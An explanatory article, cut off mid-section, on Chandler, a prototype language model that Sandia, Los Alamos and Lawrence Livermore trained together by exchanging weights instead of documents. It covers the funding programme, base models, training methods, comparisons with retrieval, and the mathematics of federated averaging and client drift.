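# Chandler: the federated AI model of Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore

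## The three laboratories and what they announced

Chandler is a prototype large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained it together while keeping their documents separate. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own files and computers, and the project's software then merged the copies into one model. Sandia announced the prototype on 18 December 2025, after about a year of work.

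### The laboratories and the programme that paid

All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The department's "Weapons Activities" budget covers the upkeep, refurbishment and acquisition of the weapons, the science and engineering needed to certify them, and the manufacture of their parts (Department of Energy, 2025). NNSA hires a contractor to run each laboratory. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, for example, and Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore. People in the weapons programme call the three sites the trilabs.

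Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive inside a warhead. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the surrounding parts, such as firing sets, batteries and the safety devices that prevent accidental detonation. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026) reports that Sandia delivered more than 18,000 weapon components over the previous fiscal year, and lists 32 flight tests of inert weapons. Los Alamos lists certifying current and future weapons among its "strategic imperatives", and its *Lab Agenda* also covers intelligence, nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response. Livermore houses El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer in mid-2025. Livermore's weapon designers used it that year to run three-dimensional simulations for the annual assessment of the stockpile, according to NNSA's *Quarterly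 Highlights* (2025).

Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), an NNSA programme, funded Chandler. The United States lost its direct way of finding out whether a warhead works when it stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Because of this, the government soon started a computing initiative, known as ASC since fiscal year 2005, to produce simulations good enough to certify weapons without exploding them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) describes the programme's work at all three laboratories for fiscal year 2025. ASC has six subprogrammes, ranging from weapon codes and physics models to the running of computer centres. Artificial intelligence is part of Computational Systems and Software Environment, the subprogramme that buys supercomputers and their software.

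ASC's planners describe NNSA as one of the world's largest producers of scientific data. They mean experimental results, design data, records from the surveillance of ageing weapons, and the output of decades of simulation. Commercial language models are trained mostly on internet text, which contains little of this data. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, a set of Sandia slides (Carlson, 2026), starts from the premise that models trained without the department's own data are of limited use for questions about its work.

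### Why the documents stay where they are

Sandia's announcement and Carlson's slides rule out collecting the three laboratories' documents in one place to train a model. Both describe the datasets, in nearly the same words, as "not easily shareable", but neither explains why. Secrecy rules are probably a large part of the reason. US law puts information about nuclear weapon design in its own category, Restricted Data, which people may read only if they have a security clearance and need the information for a particular job. The laboratories also keep separate computer networks for material of different sensitivity. But Carlson also calls the datasets "proprietary", which can cover material that is not secret but that a laboratory or supplier regards as its own. The project's staff have not said how much of the obstacle is classification and how much is ownership or administrative friction.

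Carlson also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, another common way to give a model access to private documents. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages and needs no further training. This works well inside one organisation, but across three laboratories the original difficulty remains, because both the search software and the model need access to the documents. A Sandia engineer would get help from a Livermore report only if Livermore had opened that report to Sandia's system.

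Carlson therefore states the aim on the first page of the argument: "Want to share the model without sharing the data". The idea is that a laboratory can share what it has learned without sharing its reports. Whether that is true depends on what a model learns from a document during training.

### Language models, weights and federated learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

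The result of each computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file. The largest base model that Carlson lists for the project has about 70 billion of them. In training, software runs the model over real documents and checks, at each point, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Each adjustment changes almost nothing, but after many millions of tokens the model is better at continuing text of that kind, which requires it to learn much of the vocabulary, facts and typical reasoning in the documents. One complete pass through the documents is called an epoch, and a training run may consist of several.

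A person who opened the finished file of weights would see only numbers, not documents. A model can still store some passages closely enough to reproduce them, an effect known as memorization, so unreadable weights are not necessarily harmless.

Federated learning removes the usual requirement that one computer system have access to all the training documents. *Building on Success* (Kim, 2024), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, another Department of Energy site, briefly defines it as training models locally and sharing only the updates. The three weapons laboratories each start with an identical copy of the model and train it for a while on their own documents, so the copies diverge. The laboratories then send only their weights to be averaged into a single set. Each laboratory replaces its copy with this merged set and resumes training. The cycle repeats until the run is over.

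The laboratories can choose how often the copies of the model go through an exchange. Sandia's announcement describes an exchange at each "phase, or epoch", as if the two were the same. Carlson's slides distinguish them. The test runs described there had two epochs and eight rounds, where a round is one cycle of local training, exchange and averaging, so an exchange took place after about every quarter of the documents. The announcement's wording is probably a simplification for general readers, though the laboratories may also have used different schedules in different runs.

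If the method works as intended, an engineer at Sandia can ask the merged model a question and get an answer shaped by documents that never left Livermore or Los Alamos.

### The announcement

Sandia's newspaper, Sandia Lab News (2025), announced the model on the front page of its 18 December issue, in an article by Shelby Owens titled *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* on the web. Owens reports that the three laboratories had spent the past year building a federated model as a pilot project and now had a prototype. Sandia led the work, which began with what Owens calls the "high-risk but high-reward" goal of training a large federated model across all three sites.

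She does not say what the risk was, but part of it must have been practical. The three laboratories had to prepare their documents in a common format, connect computer systems that do not normally work together, and run the same training job on processors from two manufacturers. Carlson adds that all three federated training packages the team tried had trouble at first with the size of a language model's weights. The laboratories' ASC executives also had to sign a memorandum of understanding before any weights could move.

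Siva Rajamanickam, the Sandia computer scientist who leads the project, told Owens that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they cannot access specialised data. He claims only that the prototype shows three laboratories can train one model by exchanging weights. Owens does not give the model's size, the amount of training text or any test scores. According to one caption, researchers tested the quality of the final model's output, but the caption does not include the results.

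Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's ASC office, said in the same article that NNSA will need an "enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". He called federated training a critical tool for achieving this. Hammond was describing a future need, and nothing in the article establishes that the Chandler prototype was trained on classified documents.

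The model is named after Chandler, Arizona, which the team picked as a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories in New Mexico and California. Sandia rarely uses the name. It does not appear in Carlson's slides of August 2026 or in the short entry on the federated model in Sandia News' *AI and Computing*. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* gives the subject of Rajamanickam's talk at that technology fair as "Federated LLMs for Secure NNSA National Security Data". The link between the slides and Chandler is therefore an inference, but a safe one, because the laboratories, the training software and at least one of the computers are the same. The link matters because nearly all the figures come from the slides.

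The project's long-term aims go beyond the prototype. Sandia National Laboratories' project page, *ASC Federated Models*, discusses foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for nuclear deterrence work at all three sites. Sandia hopes to use them to shorten the time needed to modernise a weapon, now more than a decade, and plans a common framework for sharing and evaluating them. It has not said how much of that decade goes into work a language model could speed up.

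### Which milestone?

Owens opens her article by saying that "a significant milestone has been not only accomplished but exceeded", but she never identifies the milestone. Both "milestone" and "exceeded" are technical terms at an ASC laboratory, though in a newspaper the phrase could be just a figure of speech.

A Level 2 milestone is work that an ASC subprogramme commits to for a given fiscal year, with a due date and completion criteria. The list of milestones is open to negotiation every year. The laboratories report each milestone's progress quarterly with a colour code, and NNSA considers the results when it sets a contractor's performance rating and fee. A laboratory therefore has a financial reason to finish on time and to have the success on record.

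A review panel judges the work. The rules at the back of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's plan require the responsible federal manager to receive the panel's membership and meeting dates a quarter in advance. At least one member must come from a different ASC programme, unless the manager agrees to an exception. Afterwards the chair, or another credible person, signs a memorandum that sets out the criteria and explains how the work "passed/failed/exceeded" the milestone's scope. This is peer review within the weapons programme, and the rules don't require anyone from outside it to take part. Owens may well have been repeating a panel's verdict when he used the word "exceeded".

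The plan, dated 5 August 2024, contains one plausible candidate, "Tri-lab AI/ML". It is the only one of the 27 Level 2 milestones in the plan's table for fiscal year 2025 that names all three laboratories. It was due on 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year.

The detailed entry for it is nearly empty. Its whole description is "Tri-lab Programming Environments Development". A programming environment is the set of compilers, libraries and debugging tools that people use to write and run code on a supercomputer, so the phrase would be an odd way to describe a language model trained across three sites. The planners typed "xxx" for the completion criteria, the customer and the supporting resources. The entry does require the laboratories to document a "handoff" to a nuclear weapons stockpile customer, but that sentence is most likely left over from a template, because it also appears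 in another unfinished entry nearby and is missing from the three finished ones.

The project descriptions for data science and artificial intelligence, later in the plan, help a little. Livermore's record for fiscal year 2024 mentions a "Tri-Lab LLM L2 Milestone", to which it contributed experiments in fine-tuning language models on its own simulation codes and their documentation. Los Alamos refers to a joint milestone from 2023 on the data infrastructure needed for AI. A federated model would have been a natural next step after these two milestones. For 2025, Sandia planned to "evaluate, develop, and deploy ASC-relevant foundation models", a description broad enough to include Chandler. Much of the other planned work had different aims, such as buying AI hardware or using language models to translate old Fortran programs into C++.

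The circumstances of the milestone and the model match rather well. ASC funded both, and the same three laboratories took part in both. Hammond, who spoke for NNSA in the announcement, is listed in the plan as the federal contact for the subprogramme that held the milestone. The dates also match, since the *Labs Accomplishments* volume covers the fiscal year that ended on the day the milestone was due, and Sandia counts the federated model among that year's achievements. However, the planners' only line of description points to a different kind of work, and the plan does not indicate that Sandia would lead.

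Chandler was probably the work that the laboratories submitted for "Tri-lab AI/ML", but neither the plan nor the announcement links the two. The August 2024 plan was a Version 0, with a final version to follow once Congress had passed the year's budget. That version, or the panel's memorandum, would show whether Chandler was the work submitted and which criteria it "exceeded". Without the criteria, "exceeded" could mean that the team trained a larger model than it had promised, used more of the laboratories' documents, or got three sites to finish a run when the milestone required only two.

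## The base models, the documents and the kinds of training

The three laboratories took language models that companies had already trained on public text, then trained them further on recent scientific papers and on the laboratories' own documents.

### Starting from a published model

Carlson lists four base models, the existing models from which further training starts. Three are from Meta's Llama 3 family: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion. The team later added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion weights. All four are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download. Federated training depends on this because each laboratory has to copy the weights, change them and pass them on. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots don't let customers do that with their best models.

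Training from scratch would take far more text than the laboratories have. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, Meta used up to 9 trillion tokens to train Llama 3.2, and 370,000 processor-hours for the 1-billion-parameter version alone. Sandia's initial set of internal documents came to about 150 million tokens, one sixty-thousandth as many. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a small project that trained a model from scratch on nuclear engineering text. The model learned the field's phrases but wrote with limited coherence. One of the next steps the paper proposes is to start from a pretrained model, even one as old and small as GPT-2.

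Meta's licence lets users modify Llama and own the modified versions, but the attached use policy forbids "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", which covers the trilabs' main work. Meta said in November 2024 that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, and the laboratories presumably rely on that permission.

Sandia has not said which base model became Chandler. It was almost certainly a Llama, because Nemotron 3 Nano came out only in December 2025, the month of the announcement. Nemotron has a different design from the Llamas. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion weights. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks six of them for each token, so each token uses only about 3.2 billion weights. The model therefore needs less computation to run than an ordinary one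 of its size, but if the laboratories retrained the whole model, they would still have to exchange all 31.6 billion weights.

### Two sets of documents

One dataset contains about 2 billion tokens from papers posted since January 2024 on arXiv, a free online archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Llama's original training text ends in December 2023, so if a Llama model can answer questions about these papers' findings after the team trains it, it probably learned the answers from that training.

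The papers are also public, so the team can put them all in one place, which it cannot do with internal documents. It can then train a monolithic model on them in the ordinary way and compare it with a federated model trained on the same papers split three ways.

NVIDIA gives 25 June 2025 as the cut-off for Nemotron's pretraining text, which may therefore include papers from the first year and a half of the arXiv set. This weakens the test of new knowledge. The comparison between federated and monolithic training is still valid, because both versions start with the same advantage.

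Carlson names four "pain points" in preparing the papers: equations, figures, references and macros. He doesn't elaborate, but the difficulties are familiar. Most physicists and mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which formulas are typed as code. Two authors can type the same equation in different code. A macro is an abbreviation that an author defines at the top of the file. `\E` might mean an expected value in one paper and an electric field in the next, and a model learns nothing useful from it without the definition. The project's models read only text, so when a sentence discusses a curve in a figure, the curve is missing from their input. Reference lists add long runs of names and page numbers, from which a model learns more about citation format than about physics.

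NVIDIA had similar problems when it collected web pages containing code and mathematics for Nemotron. It rendered each page with its layout intact, used a language model to remove menus and other clutter, and ended up with equations in standard LaTeX. The three laboratories could clean their papers in the same way, though Carlson does not describe their method.

The project exists to use the other dataset, the three laboratories' "internal scientific documents", as Carlson and his Sandia colleague Chris Siefert call them in the programme that NVIDIA (2025) published for an online conference on federated learning. Sandia's 150 million tokens are equivalent to about 15,000 reports of 10,000 tokens each. Carlson gives no figures for Los Alamos or Livermore, but says the text is "not evenly balanced" between the sites.

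Siefert told Sandia Lab News that the laboratories coordinated how they processed their text so that it would work with Torchtitan, the training software used at each site. However, nobody can inspect the whole collection, so a report that once circulated to all three laboratories could be in all three datasets and be counted three times.

Los Alamos did not have this difficulty with Prospero, a language model for fusion research that it built with NVIDIA from public documents kept in one place. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) describe how they gathered 1.3 million documents from three databases and removed the duplicates. They also warn that records of fusion experiments often lack consistent labels and need extensive processing before anyone can train a model on them. Weapons laboratories probably have many such records.

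### Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and a model as judge

Continued pretraining applies the next-word training that produced the base model to new documents. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model predicted a text:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, while one given a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total. It can use raw reports, without anyone writing questions or labels. The drawback is that the model learns to continue documents, so it may follow a user's question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it.

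Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model on questions paired with good answers. The software typically counts the loss only on the answer. The hard part is getting enough good examples. Gibson (2026) reports in *When AI meets fusion* that NVIDIA had a different language model write questions about fusion for Prospero. Los Alamos scientists reviewed a sample. Radha and colleagues report that the scientists started with 650 pairs, rewrote many, and accepted 450. For pairs based on internal documents, only staff allowed to read those documents could do this checking. Carlson's slides show continued pretraining as working and the evaluation of supervised fine-tuning as still "in progress" in August 2026.

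Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it example answers to copy. The team used Nemo-RL, an open-source NVIDIA package, with a second language model to judge the answers. In the usual sequence, described in NVIDIA's documentation for a related tool, the model being trained writes an answer, and a checking program sends it to the judge and converts the judge's written verdict into a numerical reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

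Carlson does not name the algorithm that does the adjusting. NVIDIA has demonstrated Nemo-RL with one called group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the software compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. If a judge gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, the average is 5. The 8-point answer gets $A = 1.34$ and becomes more likely, while the 2-point answer gets $A = -1.34$ and becomes less likely.

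All this writing and judging takes a lot of computing time. In continued pretraining, the text already exists, so the processors can work on all the tokens of a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write each answer one token at a time, often several answers to a question, and the judge has to evaluate them before the weights change.

Carlson reports that the team still found "Better model performance but much higher training cost", and he repeats the point in his conclusions. He gives no scores or costs, and does not say which base model the team used, what questions it asked or who marked the answers.

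How the tests were marked matters, because language models often give high marks for style. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of up to 8 billion weights on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. When a language model compared their answers with those of the original model, the trained models had made 90 per cent of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about medical facts, they reached the same point after 3.5 billion. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the language model's separate marks for clarity and helpfulness also levelled off early, while its marks for factual accuracy kept rising. If Carlson's team also used a language model to mark its final tests, some of the reported improvement could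 be better presentation.

The judge also needs a reference answer or the relevant passage from the source document. A commercial or open model was not trained on Sandia's internal reports, so without one of these it rewards any statement about them that sounds plausible, whether or not it is true.

Doll and colleagues' figures also suggest that the laboratories have rather little text. Two passes through Sandia's 150 million tokens come to less than a tenth of the 3.5 billion at which medical knowledge levelled off. The comparison is rough, since an exam covers a whole field, while a Sandia test could cover only what is in Sandia's reports. In *EvoLM* (2025), a set of experiments with small models, reinforcement learning could make a model worse in the specialist field if continued pretraining had included too little specialist text. Those models had much less general training than Llama,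 which may well need less specialist text.

### The case for looking things up

Retrieval, which looks up passages when a user asks a question, avoids most of this work. Carlson objects that the laboratories cannot easily share the documents retrieval would search.

One argument for retrieval is that the system can check each user's access rights before it returns a passage. Livermore could keep its reports on its own computers and let the system show a report only to a Sandia engineer with the right clearance and a need to know. A merged model can't restrict access this way, because everyone who can use it draws on the same weights.

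Retrieval is also easier to keep current. Staff can add a report or withdraw a faulty one, and the change can take effect within hours. To update a trained model, the three laboratories would have to arrange another training run. They would also have to repeat their training whenever they wanted a better base model, and new ones come out quickly. For example, NVIDIA (2026) released a newer 30-billion-weight Nemotron in August, the month of Carlson's slides. An engineer who has to justify a decision about a warhead would also want to see where a claim came from. Radha and colleagues add that retrieval makes it easier to trace a claim to its source, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on the document.

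None of this helps if Livermore may not show the report to anyone at Sandia. Carlson's objection holds in that case, but the restriction is a problem for training too, because the merged model would either give the engineer restricted findings or leave them out and add little. Federated training makes most sense for material such as terminology, methods and rules of thumb spread over thousands of reports, or documents kept apart by paperwork rather than secrecy. Outsiders don't know how much of the laboratories' text is like that.

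### How the two compare in tests

Nobody has published a comparison of Chandler with a retrieval system. In tests of other models, retrieval usually beats plain continued pretraining at giving a model new facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which the models were too old to know about. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

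| Model | Untrained | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The table probably understates how well continued pretraining works and overstates how well fine-tuning works. Yang and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, which limits how much a model can learn. For fine-tuning, they used questions about the same events as the test questions, which gave the models practice for the test.

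Continued pretraining works much better when the training text states each fact in many different wordings. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama on just 117 news articles. Training on the original articles helped only modestly. When a language model first rewrote each article many times in several styles, the trained model came close to the results of retrieval. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a similar method raised accuracy on questions about a small collection of documents from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, over 80 per cent of the gain from retrieval. Each weapons laboratory could rewrite its own reports in this way without showing them to the others, though this would take more computing.

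The Prospero results are more relevant to Chandler. Radha and colleagues trained the model on about 17 billion tokens of fusion literature and then fine-tuned it on over a million examples. On 250 questions written by fusion experts, its score rose by 10.7 points to about 40 out of 100. The gain was largest on qualitative questions and smallest, 4.4 points, on numerical ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model with no special training in fusion, scored 69. Retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model, from 35 to about 49, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4, which scored 63 without it.

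Radha and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to test existing models and retrieval before training models further. But the fusion literature in their study was public, and the large commercial models' training data probably included much of it. That data does not include the trilabs' internal reports, and Radha and colleagues expect further training to matter more in proprietary fields.

### Forgetting, and using both

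Training on specialist text can also make a model lose some of what it already knows, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the *EvoLM* experiments, general scores fell gradually as the amount of specialist text grew, and mixing in a little of the original kind of text limited the loss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting in models specialised for code or mathematics, and less in larger models, which is encouraging for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. General text may also help the model learn the new subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments in which mixing it in made specialist training up to twice as data-efficient. The laboratories could all add the same public text without any sharing problem.

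Some apparent forgetting is reversible. During Prospero's continued pretraining, its score on a general science test dropped, mainly because it left more and more questions unanswered. After broader fine-tuning it answered them again, and the finished model beat its base by nearly 16 per cent on that test. Retrieval can also lower scores. When Abonizio and colleagues put retrieved news articles in front of unrelated questions, scores fell further than after most kinds of training.

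Each laboratory could combine training and retrieval by running the merged model with a search of its own documents. Its staff would then get general know-how from all three sites and exact passages from their own. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that training and retrieval together gave better results than retrieval with the untrained model. The extra benefit of combining them can be small, though. In *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026), retrieval raised an untrained model's score on one test from 42 to 67 per cent, and that of a model already trained on the material from 63 to 66.

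Training can also make a model worse at using the documents a search finds. *ChipLingo* (2026), which covers models for chip design, describes models that ignored the documents they were given and answered from memory after specialist training. The remedy was further training on questions accompanied by relevant, irrelevant or partly relevant documents, so that the model learned when to use them. Carlson's slides mention no such training, and a laboratory that added a search to the merged model would need to check whether the model still used the results.

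## How the laboratories' separate copies become one model

The team has merged the three copies of the model in two ways, both of which average the weights. The older method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models such as the one that suggests the next word on a phone's keyboard, without uploading what people had typed. Their server uses a random fraction of the phones in each round, because beyond a certain point adding more phones helped less and less. The three laboratories can all take part in every round, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

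### One round of averaging

In federated averaging, a program at each laboratory, called a client, trains the local copy of the model for a set number of steps. In each step, the client's training software takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The clients then send their weights to another program, the server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

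The formula for the average is

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, and $w_k$ is the full list of weights that client $k$ sends back. Client $k$ holds an amount $n_k$ of training data, and $n$ is the total for all clients, so $n_k/n$ is the client's share of the data. Each weight in the merged model, $w$, is the average of the weights in the same position in the three copies.

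The table shows what happens to a single weight in one round. The figure of 150 million tokens for Sandia is the real size of its first set of internal documents. The other numbers are illustrative.

| | Tokens | Share of data | Weight before training | Weight after training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 150 million | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Los Alamos | 250 million | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
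| Livermore | 100 million | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Merged model | 500 million | 1.0 | | | 0.42 |

Training on Livermore's documents lowered this weight, but the increases at Sandia and Los Alamos more than offset the decrease, so the merged value is slightly higher than the starting one. All three laboratories start the next round at 0.42. For the largest Llama, the server does this sum about 70 billion times per round.

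Weighting by data treats every token alike, so the laboratory with the most text has the most influence. Equal weighting would give 0.407 in this example, and would let a small archive count for as much as a large one. Carlson does not say which weighting the project used for the internal documents, where the choice matters because the amounts are uneven. The choice hardly matters for the arXiv papers, where Sandia had 41,472 of the 124,459 examples and 709 million of the roughly 2 billion tokens, about a third of each.

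### Why an average of three models is a working model

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a bad network. A network's units have no fixed order, so two networks that started from different random weights may use different units to perform similar functions. Averaging them then combines unrelated weights.

Averaging separately trained networks works better when they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network 600 images that the other did not have. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full set of images than either network alone.

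The laboratories start from the same published Llama, and every round begins with identical copies. Starting from a pretrained model probably also helps because continued pretraining makes fairly small changes to a model that already works. *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which federated training of pretrained multilingual models came close to the results of central training, and sometimes beat them, even though each client had different languages.

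There is also an exact result behind the method. Suppose each client takes just one step of plain gradient descent. With $g_k$ for the gradient on client $k$'s data and $\eta$ for the step size, the client's new weights are $w - \eta g_k$, and the average is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(w - \eta g_k) = w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$$

The final sum is the gradient on all the data together, so one round gives the same result as one step of monolithic training, even though no document has left its site.

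But the clients would have to exchange the whole model after every step. Federated averaging avoids most of that traffic by letting each client take many steps first. In McMahan and colleagues' tests with shuffled data, a digit-recognising network needed 626 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy with one step per round, but only 20 when each client made five passes through its data in small batches before returning its weights. After the first local step, however, the copies are no longer identical, so each client computes its gradient at a different point and the equation above stops holding.

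### Client drift

Each laboratory, or client, trains its copy to lower the loss on its own documents, and the resulting weights may not suit another laboratory's documents. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the expected local gradient and the gradient for all the clients' data. The resulting error, called client drift, grows with the differences between the clients' data and with the number of local training steps.

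A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose two laboratories have equal amounts of data. The first has a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. The second has a loss of $\tfrac{9}{2}(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10 and rises much more steeply. The average of the two losses is lowest at 9. If each laboratory takes one small step per round, repeated averaging leads to 9. If each instead trains until its own loss stops falling, they send back 0 and 10 every round, and the average stays at 5.

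McMahan and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a real network. Their small language model, trained on Shakespeare, could stop improving or get worse when clients made very many passes through their data between exchanges. They suggested shortening local training as a run goes on.

McMahan and colleagues got mixed results when the clients' data differed. When they sorted the digit images so that most clients had only two of the ten digits, the network that had needed 20 rounds needed 229. With one of the other settings, averaging took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as exchanging after every step. But the Shakespeare model needed only 41 rounds when each client had the lines of one character, compared with 192 when the lines were shuffled. The researchers guessed that this was because a few characters have very large parts, which makes long local training worthwhile.

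Sant and colleagues tested drift in a language model with 2 billion weights. They gave eight clients equal amounts of data and varied how much of each client's text was in a single language. The more the clients' languages differed, the worse the shared model performed, especially in the less common languages. They trained only a small set of added weights, so drift could look different when all of a model's weights are trained. For work in one language, a model trained on that language alone was still the best choice. Similarly, a model trained only at Sandia might beat the merged one on questions about Sandia's own work. The reason to merge would then be to answer questions that draw on more than one laboratory's documents.

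The nearest published parallel to Chandler comes from Argonne. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used federated averaging to train a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on chemistry questions across four Department of Energy supercomputers, each with a different type of question. Over eight rounds, the merged model's loss on a test covering every type fell from 1.39 to 0.37. The local copies did worse than the merged model on that test in every round, which the Argonne team attributes to drift.

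The size of the gap depended on the subject. The copy trained to convert between names for the same molecule stayed closest to the merged model, probably because the other tasks also require reading molecular names. The copy trained to predict properties such as toxicity had the highest loss. It also had only 78,000 of the 3.3 million examples, so under the formula above it would have counted for about 2 per cent of the average. The experiment shows that averaging can combine specialised copies into a better general model. It had no monolithic run for comparison, so we can't tell how much the drift reduced quality.

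### How far Chandler's copies drift between exchanges

Because the copies drift, it matters whether Chandler's laboratories exchanged updates once per epoch, as Sandia Lab News describes, or after every quarter of an epoch, as Carlson describes. A quarter of Sandia's share of the arXiv papers is about 177 million tokens. Carlson does not give the batch size, but with batches of 500,000 tokens, for example, the copies would train separately for about 350 steps between exchanges. With one exchange per epoch, they would train separately for about 1,400 steps and could drift much further.

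The arXiv papers are probably an easy test of merging the copies. Carlson says only that the team split the papers three ways. If the split was random, each laboratory had much the same mixture of physics, mathematics and computer science, and the copies would have diverged little. The laboratories' internal documents must differ more, since Sandia engineers the parts around the nuclear explosive and the other two laboratories design the explosive itself. A federated model that does well on arXiv could still do worse on those documents.

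### Keeping the copies close together

The simplest remedy is to exchange more often, at the price of more traffic. Another is to penalise a copy for moving far from the shared model. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced a method of this kind called FedProx, in which each client minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

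$F_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s data, $w^t$ is the merged model at the start of the round, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, called a proximal term. The penalty is zero at the start of a round and grows with the square of the client model's distance from $w^t$. When $\mu = 0$, the client minimises only its own loss, as in federated averaging.

In the example with one weight, if $\mu = 9$ and the weight starts at 5, the two laboratories send back 4.5 and 7.5 instead of 0 and 10, so the average is 6. The average reaches 8.1 after eight rounds and eventually settles at 8.3, much nearer to the right answer of 9. A larger $\mu$ would bring the final value closer still but move the weight less in each round.

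FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over federated averaging in experiments where the clients' data differed strongly. Those experiments used small models and data chosen or constructed to be difficult, so a large language model that starts from good weights would probably gain less. FedProx also lets a slow client return unfinished work, whereas the usual practice was to leave that client out of the round.

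*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects the direction of training instead of limiting the distance. Each client keeps an estimate of the direction in which its own data pushes the model, and the server keeps one for all clients. The client uses the difference between the two, which is an estimate of its drift, to correct every local step. The paper proves that the method converges however much the clients' data differ.

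More recent methods change what the clients train, or for how long. In *FedSQ* (2026), the clients start from pretrained models, keep the pattern of active and inactive units fixed, and train only the weights that work within it. Sant and colleagues let each client pause training when its loss on held-out text stops improving, and resume if a later merged model does better on that text. Pausing could suit a laboratory with few documents, which would otherwise keep training on the same text after it stopped helping.

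### An outer optimizer

The server can also do more than replace the old model with the average. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, treats the average change over a round as a suggested direction and then takes its own step in that direction. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, explain the procedure and test it on models with up to 10 billion weights. For $M$ copies, the two parts of the calculation are

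$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\theta - \theta_m), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\Delta$$

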